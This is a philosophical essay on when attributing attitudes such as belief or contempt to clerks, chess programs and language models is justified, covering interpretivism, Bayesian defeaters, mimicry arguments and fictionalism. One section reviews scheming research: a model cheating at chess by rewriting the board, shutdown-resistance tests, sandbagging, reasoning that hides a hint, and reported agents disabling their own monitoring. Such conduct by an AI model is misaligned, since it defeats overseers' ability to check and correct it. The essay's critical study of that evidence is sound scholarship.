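An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. There are perhaps 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Even if only 10^15 of them made sense, a conversation of a hundred sentences could go in 10^1500 ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer to anyone who says that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly. It matters less to someone who treats sensible conversation as *evidence* of intelligence, because a real machine that converses sensibly probably isn't using an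 impossibly long list.

Dennett's criterion seems to imply that Block's machine is a believer, since one could predict many of its replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha. An interpretivist could accept this, or could say that fitting an interpretation is enough only if some further condition holds. *AI Wellbeing* reports that the philosopher William Child calls the second view "supplemented" interpretationism. An interpretivist who added a condition on how the agent produces its behaviour would exclude the machine, but would also concede that behaviour alone doesn't make an attitude real. That concession seems right, but it is small. It doesn't affect the clerks, because nobody wrote down in advance everything they would ever say.

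### When two interpretations fit equally well

A clerk always walks home the long way and so avoids the river villages. She may dislike the villagers, or she may like them and believe the river road is flooded. Beliefs and desires explain behaviour together, so an interpreter who attributes the wrong desire to someone can often still explain their behaviour by attributing different beliefs to them.

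Further evidence usually helps to decide between interpretations. If somebody tells her that the road is dry and she still avoids it, the friendlier interpretation looks less plausible. One could add that she doesn't trust the person who told her, but after several such additions the interpretation would become silly. Dennett nevertheless allows that two interpretations might fit everything an agent does about equally well, and better than any others. Philosophers call this indeterminacy.

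Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are inner states will say that at most one of the rival interpretations is right, even if we can't tell which from the agent's behaviour. Dennett says that in such a case there is no fact of the matter about which beliefs and desires the agent has, and that this is itself an objective fact about the agent. He thinks radically different interpretations of a human being are possible in theory but hardly ever matter in practice. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature, and on that comparison both interpretations can be right.

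The comparison works only if we can convert one interpretation into the other. A room can be at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius, but the retired clerk can't both dislike the villagers and not dislike them. It seems better for an interpretivist to say that an attribution is true if all the best interpretations include it, false if none of them do, and otherwise unsettled. It would then be true that she avoids the river road on purpose. If both interpretations survived all the evidence, it would be unsettled whether she dislikes the villagers. "The rulebook clerk despises us" would be false, because no good interpretation of everything he would do includes contempt.

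### Language models as a test

Large language models make these questions practical. They converse fluently, and researchers can inspect and alter their inner workings in ways they can't with a person's. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether these models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think beliefs and desires require both.

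They argue that the models do represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a probe might pick up information that the model itself never uses, the researchers also edited the internal activity to represent a different position. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is good evidence that it was using a representation of the board.

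Othello-GPT also did equally well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training. Block's machine would fail such a test, because it has no reply to a conversation that isn't on its list. The result is evidence against the suspicion that language models only look up what they have memorised. A model might still imitate people who hold attitudes without sharing those attitudes.

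Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. They do not object that some models can only produce text, since a person who could act only by writing might still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with bargaining games, including the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals if it had played the responder in an earlier game. This suggests some ability to plan around other people, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think it is decisive.

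They worry most about instability. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today doesn't share the interest in poetry that yesterday's agent had. Or perhaps there is a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model says different things to different people without believing everything it says.

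These replies are rival interpretations of the same transcripts. On one interpretation, there are many sincere agents that each last for a conversation, and on the other there is one lasting agent that often lies. More conversations might not settle which is better. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for people who hold that a belief is an inner representation with the right role, because those people can look for it inside the model. But researchers disagree about whether existing studies show that models internally distinguish truth from falsehood. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open how stable the models' behaviour is and whether the models have anything like lasting goals. The studies they discuss used models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, so they don't show how stable newer models are.

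*AI Wellbeing*, which Goldstein wrote with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, is more confident about language agents. It discusses a simulated town in which a program records each agent's goals and observations as sentences and feeds the important ones back to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. According to *AI Wellbeing*, every viable interpretivist theory and every viable form of narrow dispositionalism implies that such agents have beliefs and desires.

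Storing a goal in a file partly answers the worry about instability, because the same goal guides the agent across calls to the model. But the designers wrote the goal into the agent's description, and a single example, the party, doesn't show how well the agent would stick to the goal if somebody reworded the instructions. Anyone unsure about that can use the "as if" language that *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* recommends.

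### Everything an agent would do, and what people see

Even if interpretivism is true, people can still attribute attitudes that agents lack.

1. An agent holds an attitude if and only if the best interpretation of everything it would do attributes that attitude to it.
2. Observers see only some of what an agent does, and nothing of what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.
3. The behaviour they see may fit the attitude best, although the best interpretation of the agent's whole behaviour does not include it.
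4. So an attribution that fits everything observers have seen can be false.

A villager who has met the rulebook clerk only at the counter has seen just some of what the clerk would do, so the villager's attribution could be false even if interpretivism is true. Interpretivism implies only that the villager could not be wrong after taking account of everything the clerk would do.

That implication is more plausible for belief than for attitudes that involve feeling. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could know they had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. This seems right. If they steered around asteroids and asked us for fuel, we could attribute beliefs and desires to them without settling what it was like to be them. If they also ignored whatever we said and built their landing sites on our farms, we could be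 sure that they gave our interests little weight, and we might well call their conduct contemptuous. But whether they despised us would depend on whether they felt anything like scorn, which their conduct might not reveal.

The same applies if the permit office replaces its simple program with a language agent that behaves exactly as the contemptuous clerk does. An interpretivist could defend a villager who said that the agent wanted to keep them out and believed their forms weren't worth reading. Anyone defending "it despises us" would also have to show either that contempt requires no feeling or that the agent feels something.

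## Behaviour as evidence: reasonable attributions that are false

A villager watches the rulebook clerk refuse permits to twelve of her neighbours and issue them to everyone else, without looking up from the forms or giving a reason. She concludes that he despises people from the river villages. Unlike someone who says only that the refusals were contemptuous, she is making a claim about his mind. The claim is false, but it is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning.

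### How a justified belief can be false

Evidence about other people's minds almost never rules out every alternative. If only infallible evidence could justify a belief, nobody could justifiably believe that a friend was pleased with a present. Most philosophers therefore accept that a justified belief can be false. The villager doesn't *know* that the clerk despises her, but she may have good grounds for believing it.

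New information can remove those grounds, and epistemologists call such information a defeater. John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. If she hears that the clerk spent his holiday repairing the villages' flood wall, she has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that her belief is false. If she hears about the rulebook instead, she has an undercutting defeater. She knows that he would have refused her neighbours whether or not he despised them, so she can infer very little about him from the refusals.

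People often mistake undercutting for rebuttal. "He was only following the rule" explains the clerk's refusals, but it doesn't show that he likes the villagers, since a contemptuous clerk in the same office could cite the same rule. A villager who learns of the rule should return to roughly the opinion of him she held before she saw him refuse anyone.

### Two hundred clerks

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let A be the claim that an agent holds an attitude, and B the behaviour that someone observes. Then:

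P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]

P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before the observation. The result is the posterior, the probability of A afterwards.

Suppose that 60 of the 200 permit clerks in a region despise the villagers. Of these 60, 48 refuse villagers curtly, without looking up, and so do 14 of the other 140. The probability that a curt clerk is contemptuous is therefore 48 ÷ 62, or about 0.77. A villager who concludes that every curt clerk is contemptuous will be wrong about 14 of them, although her reasoning is as good in those cases as in the other 48.

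Now suppose that the regional office sends its staff on a course where they learn to copy the manner of its sternest clerk. The contemptuous clerks behave as before, but 75% of the others are now curt too. The posterior falls to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.525), or about 0.31, which is hardly more than the prior. Curtness is now weaker evidence of contempt because it has become common among clerks who aren't contemptuous, and a villager at the counter may not know this.

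The prior matters as well. Before the course, a villager who thought that only 5% of clerks were contemptuous should have concluded, on meeting a curt one, that there was about a 30% chance the clerk was contemptuous. Two villagers with different priors could therefore see the same refusal and reasonably disagree about the clerk.

Watching for longer may not help, because a rule or training course that explains a clerk's first curt refusal also explains the next eleven. With the original figures, two independent curt refusals would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.96, so someone who counts all twelve as independent evidence will become almost certain of something that her evidence barely supports.

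### Why people see attitudes that aren't there

People seem prone to underestimate how often behaviour occurs without the attitude it suggests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) reviews several explanations. According to the psychologist Justin Barrett, humans are oversensitive to signs of agency because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator used to be far less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear.

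Language is especially likely to make people attribute attitudes to an agent. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind words because the words resemble those that minds produce, much as people see faces in clouds. For most of history this inference was reliable, because practically nothing could converse fluently without thinking. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and no machine of his day came close.

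Language models may have raised that probability, though people disagree about how much. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon wears off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. If so, the persistence of the impression is weak evidence of an agent, because we would expect it whether or not there was one.

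### The argument from imitation

Gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and so look and sound like rattlesnakes. A rattlesnake's rattle indicates venom. Gopher snakes have no venom, and they shake their tails because predators that fear rattlesnakes leave them alone. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) generalise from such cases in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. An observable feature of the model indicates a further feature, such as venom. The mimic has a similar observable feature, but the best explanation of the similarity is how the receiver reacts to it, not whether the mimic also has the further feature.

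A toy that plays the word "hello" is a mimic in this sense. People who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone. The toy plays it because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting.

The argument about artificial intelligence then runs:

1. If mimicry explains an observable feature, that feature is not normally enough to show that the mimic has what the feature indicates in the model.
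2. Many AI systems, including large language models, are mimics of human beings.
3. So we cannot infer from their humanlike behaviour alone that they have the states of mind which that behaviour indicates in us.

Schwitzgebel and Pober focus mainly on consciousness but apply the argument to knowledge and intentions too. Someone who writes that Sacramento is the capital of California normally knows that it is. In the first stage of training, developers reward a language model only for matching human text. If people had written different sentences about California, the model would produce different ones, even if Sacramento were still the capital.

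Premise 2 is less secure for systems that have had further training. Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that developers also reward models for being correct and for completing tasks, so the models are no longer pure mimics. They think the argument would not apply to a system trained mainly by dealing with the world directly. This suggests that the argument is stronger for some attitudes than for others. An agent that developers have rewarded for finishing thousands of programming jobs may persist at a job because of those rewards, not merely because it is mimicking people, whereas its remark that it enjoyed the job is more likely to be mere mimicry.

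Jonathan Birch's "gaming problem" is closely related. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing an AI system for consciousness by seeing whether it intuitively grasped ideas from the philosophy of mind. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a commentary on a manifesto by Birch, quotes his reply that the test made sense only while such systems had not learned from a vast body of text in which people discuss their minds and feelings. As Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* explains, a system that shows every marker of sentience may be sentient, or may have learned how to persuade us that it is. Kristin Andrews and Birch add, in an essay excerpted by LSE (2023), that even a system that is not sentient could have objectives that it would further by persuading users that it is. A companion chatbot, for instance, might keep its customers longer by seeming fond of them.

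None of this shows that the states are absent. In the example of the clerks, imitation lowered the probability of contempt from 0.77 to 0.31, not to zero. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that they are only undercutting an inference, and that a mimic can have the feature its appearance suggests. A viceroy butterfly, for example, resembles the toxic monarch but might itself be toxic to some predator. The argument doesn't show that language models have no beliefs, just as the rulebook doesn't show a villager that the clerk is fond of her.

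### Whether good imitation requires the real thing

Some philosophers think the argument would also undermine our confidence that other people are conscious. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that nobody could distinguish from a person, however long they talked. We have no direct access to other people's consciousness either, and our everyday confidence in it rests on behaviour and interaction. Consistency therefore seems to require us to extend that confidence to the mimic or give it up for other people.

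Schwitzgebel and Pober can answer that consistency requires treating the same evidence alike, and that the same behaviour can be different evidence if it has a different origin. A curt refusal was stronger evidence before the training course than after it. Children also learn to talk by imitation, but a child who repeats a new word when she sees the object has normally understood what the word refers to, and when she cries she is normally unhappy. Schwitzgebel and Pober would more readily accept that a friendly alien is conscious than that a friendly robot is, because nobody designed the alien to resemble us and because we would be strangely lucky if humans were among the few sophisticated creatures in the universe that are conscious.

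A more damaging reply is that a mimic may need the state it imitates. If the easiest way for a butterfly to grow a monarch's colours were to make poison, the colours would indicate poison in the mimic too. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede this and remark that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that an AI agent's mimicry might depend on mechanisms functionally equivalent to those in the brain. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a modest example.

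The strength of this reply depends on the attitude being imitated. To imitate a player who knows where the pieces are, game after game, a system has to keep track of the pieces, which is a large part of knowing where they are. But imitating a contemptuous person requires working out what contemptuous people say and do, which a novelist can do without despising anybody. Good imitation of contempt is therefore decent evidence that the imitator understands contempt, but much weaker evidence that it has any.

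*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* suggests several ways to make behaviour more informative again. Developers could keep writing about consciousness out of a model's training data and see whether the model still talked as though it had experiences. Researchers could test models on material about consciousness held back from training. They could also ask many variants of a model the same question, and trust the answer more if the variants agreed. All of these are meant to find behaviour that a system without consciousness would seldom produce. Agreement between variants probably helps least, because models trained on the same books may copy the same sentences from them.

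### Washoe, Nim and the scheming models

Several research groups have reported that language models scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these reports with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird" and seemed to have invented a name for it. But a chimpanzee who sees water and a bird might simply sign both, and the researchers hadn't worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance.

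The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for apes in the African jungle. After documenting all of Nim's sessions and studying the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Clever Hans, a horse famous for doing arithmetic, had similarly been taking cues from his trainer's breathing as he stamped out answers. Nim's celebrated sixteen-sign sentence was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees had merely learned that making a lot of signs brought food or tickles sooner.

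Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. They object to its reliance on anecdotes, its missing control conditions, its vague theories, and its use of language about beliefs and desires that the results don't justify. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, then presented its wrong answers as a warning that models may hide their abilities. A model that simply follows instructions would behave in the same way. In another study, models played chess against a much stronger program. The model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. However, the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, although weak players make such moves too.

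They also propose a control for experiments in which a model is ordered both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. If the model wavers, observers may say that it wants to survive. As a comparison, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that a different dessert is better. If it wavered just as much, wavering over the shutdown order would be poor evidence that it wants to survive.

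These studies report how often models behave suspiciously, but applying Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often a model with no hidden goal would do so, which the studies don't establish. This is a reason for uncertainty and doesn't show that the models are harmless. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

The comparison of language models to actors is less convincing. An accomplished actor can improvise as a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone, and his performance doesn't predict what he will do at home. But an actor usually knows when he is on stage. If a model adopts whatever role its situation suggests, something in an ordinary office might one day lead it to act like a gangster. The model might then hurt somebody, even though it would be false to say that it had a lasting wish to hurt people.

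Rival attributions also arise outside experiments. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

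### Evidence from inside

If two attributions predict the same behaviour equally well, seeing more of it won't help anyone choose between them, but learning how it came about might. In the clerk's case, the rulebook provides some evidence of this kind, and a private diary would provide more.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader who takes this text as a record of how the model reached its answer can be wrong. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. The models frequently switched to the answer in the hint, but their written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. The written reasoning is more behaviour, and a model may have learned to produce it by imitation too.

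Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model. If they found activity that seemed to be a wish to avoid the monitor, they would still have to show that it affected the model's behaviour as a wish would. They could alter the activity and see whether the model behaved differently, as the Othello researchers did with their model's internal representation of the board.

Findings about a model's internal workings can also make its behaviour useful as evidence again. If researchers could show that a model's remarks about its feelings did not come from copying human remarks, suspected imitation would no longer be a reason to discount them. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* calls such findings "defeater defeaters".

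Findings about a model's internals still require interpretation. On one leading theory, a creature is conscious if its brain has a global workspace, which makes information available to many different processes at once. Birch expects that if researchers found a global workspace in a language model, some people would conclude that the model was conscious and others that the theory was wrong. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* answers that anyone who gives the theory some credence should become at least slightly more confident that the model is conscious, even if they also lose confidence in the theory. Similarly, if you learn that a law-abiding friend owns the gun that the police think was used in a murder, you should become more suspicious of your friend and also more doubtful that the police have the right gun. Interpretation is harder for contempt, because there is no comparable theory of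 what researchers should look for inside a language model.

### Whether the stakes change what one should believe

Before the training course, a villager could be about 77% confident that a curt clerk despised her. Is that enough for her to believe it? If she believes it and is wrong, she thinks badly of someone who doesn't deserve it. If she gives him the benefit of the doubt and he does despise her, she may keep bringing him forms that he will never read properly, and blame her own spelling.

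Defenders of moral encroachment hold that how much evidence a belief needs to be justified depends partly on what is morally at stake. Rima Basu connects this with the idea that we can wrong people by what we believe about them. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine someone with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a visiting speaker spills wine on this person's sleeve. Their spouse smells it when they get home and concludes that they have been drinking. The spouse has good evidence, but the belief is false, and the spouse seems to owe them an apology even without having said a word. If we can wrong people this way, the villager may need more evidence to believe that the clerk despises her than to believe that his office closes at five.

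One objection is that stakes affect what we should do, not what we should believe. The probability that the clerk is contemptuous is 0.77 whether the villager would lose a bus fare or a friend by being wrong. The stakes affect whether she should shout at him, file a complaint or ask him a question. To take Barrett's example, it may be sensible to run from a rustling bush if there is a one in fifty chance that it hides a predator, but it isn't sensible to believe that it does.

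A defender of moral encroachment can accept that the probability stays the same. The villager might be 77% confident and still treat the question as open, or she might make up her mind and stop looking for other explanations. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how confident she must be before she makes up her mind, so perhaps the stakes do. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes believing more like acting. The sober person may be hurt mainly because their spouse reached a verdict without asking.

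Moral encroachment also does not always favour the person under suspicion. The harm done by overlooking contempt matters morally too, and it falls mostly on the villagers. If they may not believe that anyone despises them until the evidence is overwhelming, officials who hide their contempt well will benefit.

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that people who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect themselves, because the chatbot cannot return their respect. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, consider a chatbot that asks for better treatment. They think that answering it sincerely, just because its words resemble a person's, is "compassion gone too far", and that a wise person would step back from the immediate impression of dealing with someone. Both arguments assume that current chatbots lack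 the relevant states of mind, so neither is evidence that chatbots lack them.

*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* emphasises the opposite risk, and holds that we can be warranted in giving AI systems moral consideration without being highly confident that they are conscious. This supports the objection to moral encroachment, at least for chatbots. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can suffer might reasonably treat it with some care without believing that it suffers. Van der Rijt and colleagues are also concerned with conduct, and would criticise a user who showed a chatbot the respect due to a person, even if the user believed nothing about its mind.

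The villager can treat her suspicion as a reason to ask the clerk why he refused her. If he shows her the rulebook and she still concludes from his refusal that he despises her, her belief will be as false as before, but it will no longer be reasonable.

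## As-if attributions: useful without being asserted as true

In the 1970s the designer of a chess program told Daniel Dennett what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett repeated the remark in *Brainstorms* (1978) as an example of a useful attribution, although nothing in the rival's code amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". Unlike the villager, who believed that the clerk despised her and so needed evidence, the designer need not have believed that a program had opinions about queens. An as-if attribution of this kind is justified, if at all, by its usefulness to the people who make it.

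### What the remark about the queen predicts

A chess player who brings out the queen early usually has to keep moving it, because the opponent can attack it with weaker pieces that were coming out anyway. Anyone who hears the designer's remark can therefore plan to chase the queen around the board. They can also predict what the program will do in positions it has never faced. If a pawn blocks the queen's path, the program will probably move the pawn. If the queen would be captured at once, it will probably wait, since it also plays as if it wanted to win. An opponent could not work these things out so easily from a list of the program's past moves.

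Saying that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early doesn't justify every inference that would be reasonable about a human beginner. A beginner who thinks this can tell you so, and will probably change her mind once you explain the danger. You can't argue with the program, and it won't be embarrassed when it loses the queen. Nor does the remark show that a particular line of code represents the opinion, since the habit may result from several rules that aren't specifically about the opening, such as one that awards points for every square a piece can reach.

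### A tool, a pretence or a weaker claim

On the instrumental account, the designer's words are a tool for prediction. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, compares this to accepting a premise for the sake of argument. Someone chooses to suppose that a robot has a belief because this helps them predict what it will do, without judging that the belief exists. Dennett, in an early definition of an intentional system that Datteri quotes, likewise does not claim that the system really has beliefs, though he later argued that successful prediction reveals them.

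Datteri nevertheless doubts that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without taking a position on whether the state is real, because attributing it seems to consist in having beliefs about the robot. If so, the designer has only talked as if attributing a belief to the chess program. This is partly a dispute about the word "attribute". But talking this way also carries a risk, because someone who does it every day might come to believe what they say without deciding to.

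Fictionalists say that the speaker is taking part in a pretence. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which ordinary objects serve as props. When a doll's eyes are closed, the children playing with it are supposed to imagine that the baby is asleep. Adults use props too, often to learn something about the prop itself. If you say that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you are pretending that Italy is a boot, but you have also told your listener where Crotone is.

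*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) applies this to ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really taken the program for a person, she would presumably have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory compares her instead to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

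Mallory admits that we can't be sure what the secretary believed, but a sensible way to find out is to consider what else the secretary thought and did. A belief would affect these other thoughts and actions, whereas a pretence normally has no effect outside the game. Mallory also grants that some people who deal with chatbots really are deluded.

In their account of chatbots as role players, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot that plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well. A user who pretends that the chatbot has an object in mind can predict that its answers will be consistent, but would be wrong to infer that it has been keeping a particular object secret.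 That inference could be correct for a model that writes down its choice before the game starts.

Toon, in *Fictionalism and the folk*, extends fictionalism to statements about human minds. On this view, when Ruth says that John wants to go to Madrid, she pretends that he has a certain state inside his head, and so tells us something true about him that she could not easily say without the pretence. John might run to catch a plane, or take a ferry and then a train because he is afraid of flying, or leaf wistfully through brochures because he has no money. These behaviours may have nothing in common except that each makes it appropriate to pretend that he wants to go.

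On Toon's view, a villager who says that the contemptuous clerk despises her is pretending just as much as the chess designer was. As Toon acknowledges, people don't normally feel that they are pretending when they talk about minds, and the villager would probably be offended by the suggestion. *Mental Fictionalism*, a critique of Toon, suggests that the view's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. One drawback is that we could no longer use "as if" to mark a difference between the clerk and a program. Someone can be a fictionalist about chatbots without accepting Toon's view of people.

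In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the pretence by introducing a new term. On the view he calls quasi-interpretivism, a system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines quasi-desire in the same way. Interpretivists define belief itself like this, but Chalmers takes no position on whether a system with a quasi-belief also has the belief. By his definition, people have quasi-beliefs too. Anyone who says that the chess program quasi-believes it should get its queen out early is making an assertion that could be wrong.

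Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can help us predict behaviour in much the same way as real ones. If a language model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain answer would be the most helpful, we can expect it to give that answer. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to use such terms. An AI system might represent the fact that lenders often refuse people from a certain group, or it might have the goal that those people be refused. The villagers would want to know which was true of a language agent in the permit office, and they should be able to find out before philosophers agree on whether it has a mind.

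In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that the new term conceals an important difference. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a system has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

Chalmers could reply that ELIZA hardly qualifies, because supposing that it is curious helps us predict little that we couldn't predict from knowing that it turns statements into questions. This reply explains why we find more quasi-beliefs in a language model than in ELIZA, but the difference is still one of degree. Chalmers could leave the rest of Congdon's question unanswered for now, since he introduced the term to set that question aside.

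The prefix "quasi" can also mislead, because it sounds like "not really". A writer who means to leave open whether a system believes a claim can easily end up writing that the system "only quasi-believes" it. That wording denies that the system has the belief, and nothing in the definition supports this.

### Whether people mean it literally

A careful speaker could use words like "thinks" and "knows" in any of these ways. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether ordinary people mean something less than the literal claim when they say a robot knew something. They recruited 614 people in the United States and kept the answers of 513, excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each participant read a short story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater.

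The story had twelve versions. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about the pollution and wanted it. They then rated four statements: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. People who think that robots know things only figuratively should favour the statement with quotation marks or the one with the word "information" when Jarvis is a robot, but not when he is an employee.

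Stuart and Kneer found that people's preferences among the statements did not differ significantly between the three kinds of agent (p = 0.39). Participants also attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the employee. With the other factors set aside, what the story said about Jarvis's knowledge accounted for 57% of the variation in their answers, and the kind of agent for about 1%.

However, participants had read "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been reporting the story, just as readers agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. A fictionalist could therefore accept the result. Stuart and Kneer also mention that participants may have imagined a very advanced, humanlike robot.

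When Jarvis was a robot that knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain prevented the harm, and they seemed less willing to say that it had known. The weather can't have changed what the robot knew when it spread the fertiliser, so the difference is hard to explain if participants were simply reporting what they thought it knew. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when there are real victims, people look for a human being to hold responsible. If that is right, what people say a robot knew depends partly on whom they want to blame.

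In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how as-if language affects its audience. They showed three groups videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. The companion video used Dennett's intentional stance, describing the models as having intentions. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

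| Capacities | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions that went beyond what it said. Nine months later, the researchers found the same effect in 604 new participants.

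The companion video did not make people rely more on a model's answers to factual questions. Those who had watched it gave the same answer as the model about 77% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had watched no video. The machine video reduced agreement with the model when its answer contradicted itself. People who had watched that video agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

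The effects of a single video were modest, and even after the companion video most people rated the emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. Still, a few minutes of talk about intentions made people more willing to attribute emotional capacities to the models, an inference that the remark about the queen does not support.

### Ten attitudes and a verdict on each

A survey answer doesn't show whether the respondent believes it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, and judges each by whether it misleads other people and whether it responds to evidence.

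| Attitude | What the speaker is doing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Saying it for gain, without treating it as true | Pernicious, because it misleads others |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems expected, for example in a survey | Benign |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing loyalty to a group, such as a fan forum | Pernicious |
| Imaginative affirmation | Treating it as true within a game | Benign |
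| Acceptance | Using it as a premise, perhaps as a precaution, without judging it true | Benign if the speaker makes this clear |
| In-between belief | Sincerely avowing it, though their automatic reactions do not fit | Borderline |
| Unbiased belief | Believing it on the available evidence, and ready to revise it | Benign |
| Biased belief | Holding on to it for comfort or profit against strong evidence | Irrational, but sometimes innocent |
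| Non-bizarre delusion | Clinging to something possible but implausible, at a cost to their own life | Irrational, but sometimes innocent |
| Bizarre delusion | Believing something fantastical, such as that the chatbot is a god | Irrational, but sometimes innocent |

Peters takes the technical term "innocent" from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is *epistemically innocent* if it gives the believer a significant epistemic benefit that they could not get from any less irrational belief available to them. An epistemic benefit helps a person gain knowledge or understanding, for instance by keeping them curious or calming them enough to think. A less irrational belief can be unavailable because the person cannot form it, would find it too painful, or can make no sense of it.

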